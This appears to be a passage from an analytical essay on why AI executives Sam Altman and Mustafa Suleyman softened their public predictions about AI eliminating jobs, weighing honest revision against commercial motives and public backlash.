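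Altman's defence is that he saw a real risk and thought people should talk about it. That deserves some weight. We should want forecasters to revise when events go against them, and if critics treat every revision as proof of bad faith, the sensible course for an executive is never to admit a mistake. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, offered Axios an innocent explanation for the original error, which is that the people building AI are "so close to it" that they "lose perspective". (Pincus has money in both OpenAI and Anthropic.)

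People who honestly revise a view usually explain what was wrong and what changed their mind. Altman did both, though the experiment with his own inbox was weak evidence. His view also changed less than the headlines implied. Rogelberg quotes him as saying in June 2025 that a lot of jobs would go away but that people had always been good at finding new things to do. A year later he was stressing the second point. Suleyman can't offer the same defence because he says he didn't revise his view.

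David Autor, the economist behind the task model, gave Bindley two possible explanations. The leaders may have noticed that the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected, or they may have realised that it was "simply bad business" to say their own product would wreck the economy. Both could be true of the same person, since it is easier to say something popular once the facts allow it.

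### Which explanations can we tell apart?

Suleyman may have sounded milder in June simply because he was answering a question about livelihoods rather than AI's abilities. If that were the whole explanation, he should have sounded bold again when asked about AI's abilities. In December he more or less did, but he still didn't repeat that AI would "fully" automate anything. The change of question therefore explains some of the softening, but not his caution about automation.

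Public anger could explain that caution, but the anger hasn't faded since, so we can't know whether Suleyman would have gone back to his February wording if it had. In October 2026, the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found that 64% of American adults held that view. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reported that voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure about them in November. Both came months too late to have influenced the June interview, and they show only that the hostility lasted.

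From the record, we can rule out that disappointing employment figures refuted Suleyman's forecast, or that the wish to list on the stock market was enough to silence a company that wanted to warn people. We can't tell how far Microsoft was responding to public anger and how far to commercial interest. Angry residents can block a data centre, and Microsoft needs data centres to sell AI, so "social permission" is both a political and a business concern. An executive who softened his language out of respect for the public would have said much the same things, in the same week, as one who did it to protect sales.

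Public statements also can't show whether Suleyman privately expected less automation in June than he had in February. Briefing notes for the interview or messages between him and Nadella might. Such documents occasionally become public. The trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI produced a message in which Nadella said he didn't want Microsoft to become Intel while OpenAI became Microsoft, and Patel read it to Suleyman in June. That message was about who would control the technology, not about jobs.
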